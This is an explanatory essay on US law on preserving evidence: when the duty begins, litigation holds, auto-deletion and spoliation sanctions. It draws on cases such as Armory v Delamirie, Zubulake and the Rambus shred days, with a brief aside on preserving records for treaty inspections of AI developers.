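# Litigation holds and sanctions for destroyed electronic evidence, and what they suggest for inspections of AI developers

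## What the duty to preserve evidence is

In United States civil litigation, the duty to preserve is the obligation to keep relevant evidence once a lawsuit is pending or reasonably foreseeable. It binds both plaintiffs and defendants, whether they are individuals or companies. It covers paper, physical objects such as a crashed car, and electronically stored information (ESI), the federal rules' term for anything kept in electronic form, such as email, chat, logs and databases. A party that breaches the duty risks a sanction, which is a court order against a party for its conduct in the litigation. Sanctions range from paying some of the opponent's costs to losing the case.

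### Discovery and the control of proof

The duty to preserve evidence matters because American courts rely largely on the parties to produce it. In discovery, the stage between the filing of a suit and the trial, each side can demand relevant records and testimony from the other. Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, *Producing Documents, Electronically Stored Information, and Tangible Things*, lets a party inspect, copy, test or sample relevant items in the other side's "possession, custody, or control". Under the text reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Rule 26*, each party must also hand over some material without waiting for a request, but only what it may use to support its own claims or defences. A damaging memo therefore comes out only if the opponent asks for it and it still exists.

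The U.S. Supreme Court gave the classic account of discovery in *Hickman v. Taylor* (1947). A tug sank in the Delaware River in February 1943, and five of its nine crew drowned. Three days later the owners and their insurers hired a law firm, and one of its lawyers took statements from the four survivors. A claimant for one of the dead men sued and demanded copies. The Court did not make the lawyer hand them over, because the survivors were available for questioning and a lawyer's preparation deserves some privacy. But it stressed that proper litigation needs "mutual knowledge of all the relevant facts", and that either party may force the other to disclose the facts it holds, within limits such as relevance, privilege and good faith.

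The claimant had argued that a company with a large staff of lawyers and claims agents could otherwise hide everything it learned after an accident. The Court declined to treat the issue as one of individuals against corporations, because discovery can hurt an individual plaintiff as easily as help one. The Court was right about the rule, but in many disputes one side holds most of the records. Laura Zubulake, an equities trader who sued the bank UBS for sex discrimination and retaliation, said her proof was in emails among her colleagues, stored only on the bank's computers. Judge Scheindlin (2003) recounted in *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg LLC* that in one of these emails, Zubulake's supervisor told a co-worker how to file a complaint against her. That email survived only on backup tapes, and several other tapes were missing.

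Spoliation is the legal term for destroying or significantly altering evidence, or failing to preserve it for another's use in pending or reasonably foreseeable litigation. The Second Circuit gave this definition in *West v. Goodyear Tire & Rubber Co.* (1999), and later courts repeat it. A party can therefore commit spoliation by doing nothing while evidence disappears, and inaction is often enough for electronic records to be lost.

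To avoid it, an organisation imposes a litigation hold, a set of instructions and system changes that stop the deletion of relevant records. The hold applies mainly to custodians, the people whose records are likely to matter to the case. Scheindlin called them the "key players". She rejected any duty to save every email and every tape, reasoning that large companies are almost always in litigation and such a rule would cripple them.

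### The goldsmith who kept the stones

The best-known sanction for spoliation is the adverse inference, a conclusion that the lost evidence would have hurt the party that lost it. A judge can instruct the jury that it may draw this inference (a permissive inference) or that it must (a mandatory one). Scheindlin observed that in practice an adverse inference instruction often ends the litigation.

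The idea goes back at least to *Armory v Delamirie*, a King's Bench case decided in London in July 1722. A chimney sweeper's boy had found a jewel and taken it to a goldsmith's shop to learn what it was. The apprentice took out the stones while pretending to weigh it, and told his master that it came to three halfpence. The master offered the boy that sum, but he refused it and asked for his jewel back. The apprentice returned the empty socket. The boy sued the master, who was the most famous silversmith of the century, according to Legal Action Group's *Desert island judgments*.

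Nobody could say what the missing jewel was worth, so members of the trade testified to the price of a jewel "of the finest water", meaning the best quality, that would fit the socket. Chief Justice Pratt told the jury that unless the goldsmith produced the jewel and showed it to be something less, they should "presume the strongest against him" and award the value of the best, which they did. The socket showed the jewel's size, so the jury had to presume only its quality. If the presumption was unfair to the goldsmith, he could easily have rebutted it by bringing the jewel to court.

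In *Nation-Wide Check Corporation, Inc. v. Forest Hills Distributors, Inc*, Judge Breyer (1982) gave two reasons for inferring that destroyed evidence was unfavourable to the party that destroyed it. The first is that a person who knows that a document bears on a lawsuit and destroys it is more likely to have feared its contents than a person in the same position who keeps it. The second is a policy reason. The inference discourages destruction and puts the risk of a wrong judgment on the party that created the risk. Breyer thought that *Armory* could not rest on the first reason alone. The goldsmith showed that the jewel was worth something by keeping it, but he did not show that it was of the finest quality, so the direction to presume this was partly a punishment.

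Breyer's own case shows how strong an inference the policy can support. A retailer, Forest Hills, sold money orders for Nation-Wide and stopped passing on the proceeds as its finances failed, leaving $71,417.69 unpaid. It then turned its assets over to assignees to liquidate for its creditors, and they collected more than $600,000. Nation-Wide could claim ahead of the general creditors if it traced its money through a string of bank accounts into that fund. Shortly after Nation-Wide sued, one of the assignees, a lawyer, left many of the retailer's records, including all its cheques for 1974, with the landlord of the storage premises, who was free to dispose of them. The lawyer said he wanted to save storage costs.

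Nation-Wide could document the full route of only $1,204.85. The trial judge inferred that the discarded records would have traced the rest, although he found no bad faith, only "knowing disregard" of the claim. Breyer and his colleagues upheld the judgment. They conceded that the discarding was perhaps weak evidence of what the records contained, but reasoned that Nation-Wide had other evidence that the money had reached the fund, and that the judge could give the loss extra weight to deter other assignees from doing the same. An inference like this is much safer when it completes a case that a party has already largely built than when it is the whole case.

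Courts now usually say that sanctions have three purposes, which are to remedy, deter and punish. The Second Circuit has said that a sanction should discourage spoliation, place the risk of a wrong judgment on the wrongdoer, and return the injured party to the position it would have been in if the evidence had survived. It applied this test in the case of Ronald West, who was injured when a tyre exploded as he inflated it. Without telling the manufacturers he was suing, his lawyers let the air out of a second wheel that he had mounted the same day. West also sold his tyre-changing machine and air compressor a month before the manufacturers were due to inspect them. The trial judge dismissed the suit, but the Second Circuit found dismissal too drastic and told the judge to consider a milder sanction.

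A court may issue a different order depending on which of these purposes it is pursuing. If it wants to repair the harm, it will ask how much the lost evidence mattered to the other side, whereas punishment turns its attention to the state of mind of the party that lost it. Dropkin (2002), a note in the *Duke Law Journal*, treated the adverse inference as mainly a tool for restoring balance in the pending case and left punishment and deterrence to other responses, while Breyer gave punishment a larger role.

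In *Silvestri v. General Motors Corp* (Niemeyer, 2001), the loss of a car as evidence severely harmed the defendant. Mark Silvestri had crashed his landlady's car, and its airbag had not inflated. An expert his lawyer hired advised that General Motors needed to see the car, but nobody told the company. The car sat unrepaired for more than three months before an insurer took it over and sold it to a body shop, which repaired it. General Motors heard of the accident almost three years after it happened, when Silvestri sued. Silvestri had neither owned the car nor damaged the evidence after the crash. The appeals court still upheld the dismissal of his case because his side had known that the car mattered, had had access to it, and had deprived the company of the measurements it needed to reconstruct the crash.

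### What electronic records changed

Unlike a car or a bundle of cheques, electronic records can be numerous and stored in many places at once. *Managing Discovery of Electronic Information*, a pocket guide for federal judges (Hedges, Rothstein and Wiggins, 2017), reports that the average employee sends or receives more than 100 electronic messages per working day, or nearly 2.5 million a year for an organisation of 100 people. A single memorandum may exist in draft and final versions on the computers of its author, reviewers and recipients, and also on company servers, home machines, flash drives, backup tapes and the servers of an outside host.

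The copies make a search expensive, but they also make a loss less likely to be final. In commentary reproduced by e-Discovery Team, the committee that drafted the current federal rule on lost ESI noted that a loss from one source may do no harm when substitute information exists elsewhere. Even a deleted file may be recoverable until the computer writes over it, though recovery can be slow and costly.

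Electronic records are also fragile in ways that paper is not. Much of what a litigant may want is in a file's metadata, the data about the file that most users never see, such as who created it, who edited it and when. Opening the file alters some of this data. A spreadsheet saved as a PDF loses its formulas. Computers automatically reuse storage space, and many email systems erase messages after a set retention period, which is called auto-deletion.

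Auto-deletion can leave a careless company with no emails at all, whereas neglected paper files usually survived. Someone has to intervene early to prevent this loss. Hedges and colleagues called a litigation hold vital for this reason, and pointed out that a company may need one well before anybody files a complaint.

Automatic deletion also weakens the reasoning behind the adverse inference. Breyer compared two people who both know that a document matters, one of whom destroys it. A program that erases every message after thirty days erases helpful and harmful messages alike, so the erasure is no evidence of what any message contained. A person's decision to let the program run after a lawsuit becomes foreseeable may be evidence. *Notes on 2006 amendments to FRCP 37(f)*, written for an earlier version of the rule, warned that a party may not exploit the routine operation of its systems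 to destroy information it is required to keep, and that good faith may require it to suspend that routine. The hard question in the recent antitrust cases against Google is whether the company meant to lose the chats it left on auto-deletion.

People can still delete evidence themselves after a company turns off automatic deletion. American Inns of Court's *Avoiding Spoliation Penalties* describes a January 2025 Delaware decision in a shareholder suit over Facebook. The company's chief operating officer and one of its directors had received a hold notice and reminders from counsel, but both deleted relevant emails from personal accounts that they had at least occasionally used for company business.

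### Where the duty comes from

No federal statute or rule sets out the general duty to preserve evidence. It is common law, which judges developed case by case. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, as amended on 1 December 2015, governs only what a court may do once a party has lost electronically stored information (ESI) that it should have kept. The Federal Judicial Center's *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2015) states that the rule "does not create a duty to preserve ESI". *Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article in the journal *Judicature*, points out that a lost email now falls under the rule, while a lost notebook or a wrecked car remains under older case law, which differs between federal circuits. The Advisory Committee on Civil Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2026) lists the proposed changes to the civil rules that were published for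 comment in August 2025, and none of them concerns Rule 37.

Other laws can require an organisation to keep certain records for a fixed period, whether or not anyone is suing or investigating. This standing retention duty is separate from the duty to preserve evidence. According to the drafters' note quoted in the *Judicature* article, a party with an independent obligation to keep a record did not necessarily have a duty to keep it for a particular lawsuit.

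The common-law duty has two features that limit its use outside court. First, according to *Amended Rule 37(e)*, a later *Judicature* article, it is owed to courts, not the opposing party. Niemeyer likewise traced the power to punish spoliation to a court's inherent authority over its own proceedings, and held that spoliation does not by itself give the injured side a separate claim, though some states allow one. The duty therefore depends heavily on a judge with a case to manage. Second, the duty starts only when an event or state of knowledge, called the trigger, occurs. However useful its records would have been, a company does not breach the duty by deleting them before that point, when no lawsuit is in view and no other law requires it to keep them.

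Both features are relevant to proposals for international oversight of AI developers. Suppose a treaty allowed challenge inspections, in which a state that suspects a breach can have a site in another state inspected at short notice. The inspectors would want to know what the developer had done in the preceding months, and much of the evidence would be in logs and messages that software deletes on a schedule. Can a duty that starts with an event protect those records?

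## When the duty begins

The duty to preserve begins only when litigation is pending or reasonably foreseeable, so parties often fight over the date. The test is objective. Judge Linn, writing for the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, explained in *Micron Technology, Inc. v. Rambus Inc* (Linn and Gajarsa, 2011) that a judge asks whether a reasonable party in the same circumstances would have foreseen litigation, whatever the party itself foresaw. A potential claim or a distant possibility of a lawsuit is not enough to start the duty, but the suit need not be imminent. Trial judges have wide discretion between these points, and the Federal Circuit overturns their findings on the date only for clear error.

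Lawyers also speak of "reasonable anticipation" of litigation. The Sedona Conference's *Commentary on Legal Holds, Second Edition* (2019), guidance from a legal research institute, says that an organisation reasonably anticipates litigation when it is on notice of a "credible probability" that it will become involved in a suit, seriously contemplates bringing one, or takes specific steps to do so. For defendants, this wording seems slightly more lenient than the Federal Circuit's, and the difference could decide a close case. The commentary treats the duty as starting only when an organisation concludes, or should have concluded, that litigation is probable, whereas Linn refused to require that it be "probable without significant contingencies".

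### The usual triggers

The clearest trigger is a complaint, because a defendant that has received one knows it is being sued. A formal notice that an organisation is the target of a government investigation is about as clear, and a request for an inspection under a treaty probably would be too. But these documents set only the latest date on which the duty could begin, and it may have begun much earlier. In the antitrust cases against Google, for example, the trigger date determined which of the deleted chats Google should have preserved.

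Whether a demand letter triggers the duty depends on what it says and who sent it. The Sedona Conference contrasts two decisions. In *Goodman v. Praxair Services* (2009), a federal court in Maryland held that a letter openly threatening litigation puts the recipient on notice. In *Cache La Poudre Feeds v. Land O'Lakes* (2007), a Colorado court found no duty where the letter mentioned possible "exposure" but also an amicable resolution. The court required more than "an equivocal statement of discontent". The duty can also begin without a letter, as Samsung's did when Apple told Samsung's senior executives in a presentation that it believed Samsung was infringing Apple's patents.

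The sender and recipient of a letter may come under the duty at different times, or the duty may apply to only one of them. Suppose a business receives a letter demanding that it stop using a trademark, and it agrees and stops. According to the commentary, the business has no reasonable basis to expect a suit and need not preserve anything. The sender's duty begins no later than the day it decides to write. But a recipient cannot always rely on a letter's vagueness to avoid the duty. In *Stallings v. Bil-Jax* (2007), a Virginia court noted that an unclear letter had given the defendant "some notice" and that the defendant had ample time to ask for details.

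A subpoena, a formal demand for evidence, usually creates only a limited duty to preserve evidence when it goes to an organisation outside the lawsuit. The recipient must not knowingly destroy what the subpoena covers, but it need not suspend its ordinary deletion policies, and its obligation normally ends once it has handed the material over. The full duty begins if the recipient has reason to think it will be sued itself. For example, a venture capital firm received a subpoena in the copyright litigation over Napster, the music-sharing service. The court found that the firm's duty began a month later, when there were clear signs that the record companies would sue Napster's investors. They sued the firm almost three years after that.

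A regulator's inquiry can start the duty before any official letter arrives. The Sedona Conference gives the example of a reputable news report about a coming investigation, where the report fits facts the organisation already knows. Statutes may impose further obligations, some with criminal penalties, when a government investigation is expected.

Internal incidents are the least predictable trigger. A plant explosion with severe injuries or an airplane crash normally starts the duty, because such events typically lead to lawsuits. Courts have disagreed about smaller accidents. A Nevada court held in 2016 that an incident report about a customer's fall was enough to start Walmart's duty, but a Pennsylvania court had decided a year earlier that a fall in a grocery store did not by itself make a suit objectively foreseeable. Courts have also disagreed about whether lawsuits against others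 in the same industry start a company's duty. In *Phillip M. Adams & Associates v. Dell* (2009), a Utah court found that awareness of similar litigation against others started the duty many years before the suit. A Florida court rejected a similar argument in 2018, in litigation over the drug Abilify.

A party's own plan to sue is a much clearer trigger, since the party knows its intentions and largely controls whether the suit happens. Courts often look for when a plaintiff decided that legal action was appropriate. But a company may plan a suit for years before making a final decision, and it may have strong reasons to clear out its files in the meantime.

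### Rambus and its shred days

Rambus, founded in 1990, designed computer memory and licensed the designs to manufacturers. Its technology, RDRAM, competed with the industry standard SDRAM, but Rambus believed that SDRAM also used its inventions. Many RDRAM licensees also made SDRAM. Rambus wanted royalties on both, but if it sued these companies too early, it could lose the partners RDRAM depended on.

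In October 1997 Rambus hired Joel Karp to run its patent licensing, and in January 1998 its chief executive told him to prepare a licensing and litigation strategy. Karp met a litigator, Dan Johnson, on 12 February. Johnson warned that the royalties Karp had in mind would lead to a lawsuit instead of a licensing programme, and advised Rambus to adopt a document retention policy. Karp's notes described such a policy as a way to make the company "battle ready". In March Karp presented the strategy to the board, with a list of possible defendants and courts and a proposed royalty of five per cent. *Micron Technology, Inc. v. Rambus Inc* (U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware, 2013) records that RDRAM licensees had been paying one or two per cent.

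Rambus began the destruction in July 1998, when it magnetically erased all but one of 1,269 backup tapes, each able to hold about 100,000 documents. It kept the last tape because a document on it helped to establish the date of Rambus's invention. Karp's slides introducing the new policy to employees were titled "BEFORE LITIGATION", and he told them to look for helpful documents to keep. On 3 and 4 September the company destroyed 400 boxes of paper at its first "shred day".

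In October Karp advised waiting to sue until the manufacturers had committed to RDRAM, probably in early 2000. Late in 1998 he wrote a memo about what he called a "nuclear winter", the "very unlikely" event that Intel, the most important customer for RDRAM, abandoned it. In the memo he named companies to sue and noted that Rambus had already charted how Micron's chips infringed its patents. The following April Karp had the company's outside patent lawyer purge his files too.

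Rambus obtained the first of the disputed patents in June 1999. Its goals for the next quarter included being ready to sue at 30 days' notice and organising the "1999 shredding party". In July its lawyers drew up a timeline with 1 October as the filing date. On 26 August Rambus destroyed another 300 boxes, weighing between 9,000 and 18,000 pounds, and kept no record of their contents.

Rambus imposed a litigation hold in December 1999 and sued its first target, Hitachi, on 18 January 2000. In August Micron sued Rambus in Delaware for a ruling that it did not infringe Rambus's patents and that the patents were invalid. Hynix, then called Hyundai, filed a similar suit in California the next day. Both companies argued that Rambus had committed spoliation.

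Two trial judges then reached opposite conclusions on facts that Rambus itself called "virtually the same". In January 2006 Judge Whyte in California found no spoliation. He reasoned that Rambus could not sue until its patents issued, rival chips reached the market, Rambus examined them, its board approved negotiations, and a manufacturer refused a licence. He thought the path to litigation was "neither clear nor immediate" until late 1999 and called the shredding a permissible business decision. Rambus later won a judgment of about $349 million. In January 2009 Judge Robinson in Delaware found that litigation had been reasonably foreseeable no later than December 1998, and held the patents unenforceable against Micron.

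The Federal Circuit decided both appeals on 13 May 2011. It upheld the Delaware finding of spoliation and, in *Hynix Semiconductor Inc. v. Rambus Inc* (Linn and Gajarsa, 2011), threw out the California finding. Rambus had argued that litigation is foreseeable only when it is probable and free of significant contingencies. Linn replied that a contingency delays the duty only if the party cannot reasonably foresee how it will be resolved. Rambus expected the patents to issue and the rival chips to appear. It also had good reason to expect refusals, because its lawyers had told it the royalty would lead to a lawsuit. The contingencies affected when Rambus would sue much more than whether it would.

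Whyte had also relied on the absence of board approval and a litigation budget in mid-1999. Linn accepted that this might show a suit was not imminent. But nothing in the record suggested that Rambus had obtained either by January 2000, when it sued Hitachi, so their absence was poor evidence of what Rambus could foresee.

In the Micron appeal, Linn gave further reasons for finding that the duty began before the second shred day, in August 1999. Rambus had adopted its retention policy as part of a litigation strategy, knew which companies it thought were infringing, and had chosen targets and courts. As the patent owner, it also decided whether to sue, so it could foresee a suit more easily than a manufacturer could. Because litigation was foreseeable before the second shred day, Linn did not need to fix an exact date.

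Judge Gajarsa agreed that Rambus had committed spoliation in the Micron case and that the duty can begin before litigation is imminent, but he would also have upheld the California finding. He objected that the majority was using its "flexible" standard to overturn a trial judge's finding and to replace the law of the regional appeals courts. On his approach, the same acts would have counted as spoliation in Delaware but not in California. The majority had the better argument, because Whyte had treated the mere presence of contingencies as decisive without asking how likely Rambus was to overcome them, which went beyond weighing the facts differently.

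The appeals court sent both cases back for decisions on sanctions. In 2013 the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware found bad faith and again held the patents unenforceable against Micron. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Hynix Semiconductor Inc. v. Rambus Inc* (2012) treated the Delaware finding of spoliation as binding. According to eDiscovery Daily Blog, Whyte now found that litigation was not foreseeable when Rambus erased backup tapes in July 1998 but was foreseeable by the first shred day, less than two months later. This meant the duty began more than a year earlier than he had previously found, and before the latest date Robinson had set. In *Order (1) Denying SK Hynix's Motions for Summary Judgment Etc* (2013), he reduced what Hynix owed by $250 million.

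### When employees' fears become the company's knowledge

Rambus's chief executive ordered its litigation strategy and its board heard it, so the company undoubtedly expected litigation. Before the trader Laura Zubulake sued UBS, the first people to expect a lawsuit were her supervisors and co-workers.

The duty had certainly begun by August 2001, when Zubulake filed a discrimination charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that handles such complaints. Scheindlin placed its start in April. Employees had started to label emails about Zubulake "UBS Attorney Client Privilege", although they copied no lawyer and the contents were not legal. Her supervisor also admitted that a possible suit had been in the back of his mind when he wrote to colleagues about her.

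In Scheindlin's view, a whole firm does not generally have to start preserving evidence just because one or two employees think a colleague might sue. At UBS, however, almost everyone associated with Zubulake had recognised that she might sue. Scheindlin concluded that the relevant people anticipated litigation in April, so the duty began then.

On this reasoning, the number of worried employees matters less than their connection to the dispute. Other courts have reached a similar position through the general law on when employees' knowledge is attributed to their organisation. The Sedona Conference cites a 2013 federal appeals decision under which a company is treated as knowing what its employees know about subjects within their duties. Some courts add that the knowledge must be material to those duties. A supervisor's fear of a discrimination claim from someone on the team would meet either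 test, but gossip in another department probably would not.

Labels like those at UBS can work against a company in another way. American law protects work product, meaning documents that a lawyer or party prepares in anticipation of litigation. According to the commentary, a party that claims this protection for a document may be admitting that it already anticipated litigation when it created the document. The party would then have difficulty arguing that its duty to preserve began later.

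### What the trigger leaves out

Rule 37(e) applies only to electronic information that a party should have kept "in the anticipation or conduct of litigation", so a court cannot use it to sanction a party for losing information before the duty to keep it began. A retention policy is not wrongful just because it keeps information from others. Linn quoted the Supreme Court's remark in *Arthur Andersen v. United States* (2005) that such policies are common in business, and that a manager may ordinarily tell employees to follow a valid one.

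The duty may also reach different records at different times. In *Marten Transport v. Plattform Advertising* (2016), letters between the parties' lawyers triggered the plaintiff's duty in 2013. A Kansas court held that the duty did not cover one employee's internet browsing history until 2015, when the defendant first made allegations to which the history might be relevant. The plaintiff had already lost the history by then, and the court refused sanctions. A party preserving evidence for one dispute can therefore lose records that matter to a later allegation without breaching its duty.

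Other record-keeping laws fill this gap only in part. The drafters of the 2015 rule, whom The Sedona Conference quotes, observed that such laws may serve purposes unrelated to the lawsuit, so breaking one does not by itself prove that a company's efforts to preserve evidence for the case were unreasonable. In an earlier ruling, for instance, Scheindlin held that Zubulake was not an intended beneficiary of a securities regulation that required brokers to keep their communications. In *EEOC v. JetStream Ground Services* (2017), an employer had disposed of employment records that a federal regulation required it to keep. The appeals court held that the violation did not require an adverse inference instruction, because the employer had not meant to deprive anyone of the records, and testimony could replace them.

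A breach of another duty can still be useful evidence. The Second Circuit noted in 2001 that several courts had allowed an inference of spoliation when a party destroyed records that a regulation required it to keep. A company's own rules may also count against it. In *Coale v. Metro-North Railroad* (2016), a Connecticut court was willing to treat the requirements in a railroad's accident investigation manual as obligations to preserve evidence for litigation. An internal policy may also show that the company considers litigation likely after a certain kind of incident, which bears directly on what it could foresee.

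### Early deletion, hindsight and a fixed date

A test based on foreseeability faces two serious objections. It rewards a company for deleting records before anyone has a dispute with it. It also lets a judge who knows that a lawsuit followed decide, years later, that the company should have seen it coming. The drafters of Rule 37(e) warned courts against such hindsight, and The Sedona Conference says that courts should evaluate a decision by its good faith and reasonableness at the time. This advice is sound but hard to follow, and the test can offer little certainty, as the two dates Whyte gave in the Rambus litigation show.

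A duty that began on a fixed date, such as the filing of a complaint, would tell a company and its opponents exactly when deletion had to stop, but it would be easy to evade. Rambus had almost the same rule in its own policy, which let employees destroy relevant evidence until litigation commenced. Because it controlled both the shredding and the date of its first suit, it could have emptied its files in August and sued in January without breaking a fixed-date rule. Linn objected in the Hynix case that even Whyte's narrower version of foreseeability, which is harder to evade than a filing date, left the party with the most control over the documents, and potentially the most to gain from destroying them, free to do so.

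In deciding whether a lawsuit was foreseeable, a court can also consider why a company deleted its records. Linn distinguished Rambus's policy from a long-standing schedule that a company follows for general business reasons, even if those reasons include a general concern about lawsuits. Courts are relatively unlikely to treat deletion under such a schedule as spoliation, but much more likely to do so if the company created the schedule while choosing whom to sue.

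The test answers the objection about early deletion well when there is evidence of a plan, but such evidence is often hard to get. Much of what the courts knew about Rambus's intentions came from its communications with its lawyers, which are normally confidential. Judges ordered Rambus to hand them over only after finding signs that the destruction might have been a crime under California law. The test also doesn't cover a company that adopted a short deletion schedule for ordinary reasons, years before any dispute, and followed it until the duty to preserve began, even though its opponents may lose evidence as valuable as anything Rambus destroyed.

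## What a litigation hold requires

Once its duty to preserve evidence begins, an organisation must use a litigation hold to identify the relevant records and stop people and software from deleting them. According to IADC's *To Have and to Hold* (2023), a practitioners' white paper, most holds follow roughly the same steps, although the requirements vary between courts and even between individual judges.

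### From the first list to the release

The organisation's lawyers first list the issues in dispute, the likely custodians and the systems that store their records. They rarely forget email but can easily miss other systems. In a suit by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, a court gave the clinic company Mia Aesthetics until 18 September 2025 to produce records. EDRM's *EEOC v. Mia Aesthetics Clinic ATL, LLC* (2026) reports that the company produced 22 emails and nothing from its customer database, workplace chat service or internet phone service. The missing data may still have existed, but a hold that omits such systems lets their data expire.

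Sometimes the omitted systems contain the most important evidence. SKOUT, a security company, monitored the network of the insurer Greater New York Mutual. After a ransomware attack, the insurer sued SKOUT for failing to notice the warning signs. The best evidence of what SKOUT had noticed was in its alarm history, support tickets and Slack messages, but SKOUT never imposed a hold and failed to preserve data of all three kinds. *Court Imposes Spoliation Sanctions Against Cybersecurity Provider That Failed to Preserve Evidence* (Weiss, Turner and colleagues, 2026) reports that in April 2026 a New York state judge found this to be gross negligence.

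Next, the lawyers send each custodian a written notice that describes the dispute and the records to keep. Hinshaw's *New York Appellate Court Adopts Zubulake, Imposes Spoliation Sanctions* (2012) explains that under New York law, a party that reasonably anticipates litigation and sends no notice runs a high risk of sanctions. But a notice achieves little if nobody checks that its recipients understand it. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Infab Co. Inc. v. Donald J. Cusick* (2025) describes a witness who deleted relevant text messages and testified that counsel had never asked him to check his phone. His side later copied the phone's contents but could not recover the texts.

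Meanwhile, the IT department has to suspend auto-deletion for every custodian. This is usually the most urgent step, because a system that erases messages after 30 days destroys another day's worth each day it runs. The step also depends on a complete list of custodians. In a suit against the medical device maker Medtronic, twenty custodians lost some or all of their data. ACEDS's *Why Every Litigator Should Read Staggers v. Medtronic* explains that Medtronic had never added some of them to the hold and had added others late. An old email archive might have filled the gaps, but Medtronic had shut it down in February 2021.

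Some records will disappear even when auto-deletion is off, so the organisation has to copy them. A departing employee's phone is a common example. In the *Infab* case, a custodian resigned after the hold began, and the company had not copied his devices before he left. A supplier may also retire a product. PharmacyChecker, a website that brought an antitrust suit, needed to prove that it had lost visitors from search engines. The evidence was in a Google analytics service that Google was closing. As Twigger recounts on the legal podcast *Meet and Confer*, an IT employee tried to save the data by downloading it without direction from a lawyer, but 19 months of detail about where visitors had come from were permanently lost. The employee probably did not know which details the case depended on. In September 2025 a federal court in New York ruled on the resulting motion for sanctions.

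A hold that works at first can fail by its third year, as staff change jobs and the company replaces its software. Lawyers therefore send reminders, but these don't show whether the records still exist. An audit can check this, for instance by looking for a custodian's oldest messages. Audits may also uncover deliberate deletion, which reminders did not prevent in the Delaware suit over Facebook.

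When the dispute ends, the organisation releases the hold and normal deletion resumes. Several of the Medtronic custodians lost data when a hold for a different matter ended, because a two-year retention policy began to erase their older records before anyone had added them to the hold for the pending case. To release a custodian safely, a company has to check every other hold and foreseeable suit that might involve that person.

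An Illinois federal court sanctioned an insurer in a long dispute over coverage for opioid lawsuits. Morgan Lewis' *Illinois Federal Court Sanctions Insurer for Failing to Preserve Documents* (2026) reports that the court found the insurer had intentionally failed to preserve emails and underwriting records. The court ordered an adverse inference instruction and made the insurer pay the policyholder's costs of bringing the motion. Morgan Lewis' *Insurer Spoliation Ruling Flags Continuing Duty To Preserve* (2026) concludes that the duty may outlast a particular case if related litigation remains foreseeable, and advises companies to reassess their holds periodically.

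### Why employees should not choose what to keep

A company can preserve messages centrally, with a setting that keeps a copy whatever the employee does. Or it can leave auto-deletion on and ask each employee to save what is relevant, as Google did with many of its chats. Central preservation is much more reliable, even if every employee is honest.

Most employees cannot judge which messages are legally relevant. Suppose a company tells a sales manager to keep messages about a pricing dispute. The manager may save the message that announces a new price and let the system erase one that reads "call me, don't write this down". The second message doesn't mention a price, but it may be the best evidence that the manager knew something was wrong. In a discrimination suit, a supervisor's remarks about other team members may matter as much as those about the plaintiff. To recognise such evidence,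 an employee would need to know the legal claims and likely defences, which often change during a case.

Time pressure makes this worse. If chats vanish after a day, the employee has to decide whether to keep each one on the day it is written, and loses it by doing nothing. The employee may also be the person whose conduct is in question. Mistakes are hard to detect, because a lawyer who reads the surviving messages cannot see what is missing.

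Settings on personal devices create the same problem. The Delaware Court of Chancery described a hedge fund's head trader who had set his iPhone to delete texts after 30 days and never changed the setting after he received a hold notice. He could have stopped the deletion by changing that one setting, without judging which texts were relevant.

Central preservation usually does not reach personal phones and private accounts, so the company still depends on its employees to preserve what is on them. It also keeps a lot of irrelevant material. Lawyers can sort through that material later, when they know what the case is about, but nobody can reverse an employee's decision to let a message expire.

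### Reasonable steps, not perfection

Almost every large hold loses some information. Rule 37(e) allows a court to act only if a party "failed to take reasonable steps" to preserve what was lost, and its drafters acknowledged that perfection is often impossible. The *Judicature* article *Rule 37(e)* describes the reasonable-steps requirement as an objective test. A company that ran a careless hold fails it even if it meant well, and its motives matter only when the court chooses a sanction.

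The steps a party must reasonably take to preserve data depend partly on what is at stake. A company need not spend more on preservation than the dispute is worth. The drafters also told courts to consider a party's resources and experience of litigation. A company with a legal department has little excuse for overlooking automatic deletion, but a person suing an employer for the first time may not realise that their phone is deleting old texts.

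Perfect preservation is impossible, but that does not excuse every loss. In *Resendez v. Smith's Food & Drug Centers* (2015), decided before the current rule took effect, a supermarket had lost the video of a customer's fall. It had learned ten days after the accident that she had hired a lawyer. The store argued that this is not a perfect world and that employees do not always follow policies. The judge called this a "cavalier disregard" of its duties and approved an adverse inference instruction. Saving one video is far easier than tracking years of email across a large company, so the supermarket had much less excuse for losing it. When a hold covers many people, a court may have to consider each of them separately. According to ACEDS, Judge Harvey analysed fourteen disputed custodians one by one in an April 2026 ruling in the Medtronic case.

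A party may also escape sanctions if an event outside its control, such as a flood, caused the loss. But a court may ask whether the party knew of the risk and protected against it. It would probably not excuse a company that kept its only copy of the evidence in a basement that often flooded.

### Records that someone else holds

Companies store much of their data with outside suppliers, and Rule 37(e) applies only to parties to the lawsuit. But a party is responsible for records held by an outsider if it has control over them, and courts often find control where the party has a contractual right to obtain the records. Courts have sanctioned a party that lost data because it stopped paying the company that stored it. Family ties can also be enough to make a party responsible. A court sanctioned a woman and her business colleagues after her husband destroyed a hard drive, because they had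 taken no steps to protect the data and the court did not believe that he had acted alone.

*Rule 37(e)* also discusses *In re NTL, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2007), in which a corporate reorganisation separated a defendant from its records. Investors had brought a securities fraud class action against NTL before it went bankrupt. NTL emerged from bankruptcy as two companies. NTL Europe kept the liability for the lawsuit. New NTL, which was not a defendant, took the operating business and all the documents, and later destroyed a lot of electronic information in a computer upgrade.

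The court imposed an adverse inference on NTL Europe, although the company had not held the lost data. It gave three independent reasons for finding that NTL Europe had control of the data. First, the agreement that divided the companies entitled NTL Europe to access the documents. Second, the duty to preserve had begun before the division. Third, it would have been patently unfair to let a structure that the defendants had helped to arrange frustrate discovery. The decision seems right, because otherwise a company could avoid its duty by moving its files to a sister company that was not being sued.

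A vendor's mistake can also lead to sanctions. Law360's *Allianz Affiliate Hit With Sanctions Over Data Spoliation* reports that in 2026 a New York federal court sanctioned a Bermuda-based affiliate of the insurer Allianz after a software vendor accidentally deleted relevant data. The affiliate was pursuing a subsidiary of the energy company Enel in arbitration over a "proxy revenue swap", a contract that exchanges a power plant's uncertain revenue for steadier payments. The dispute appears to be the one in OffshoreAlert's *Allianz Risk Transfer (Bermuda) Ltd. v. High Lonesome Wind Power LLC* (2022), a complaint seeking $203 million.

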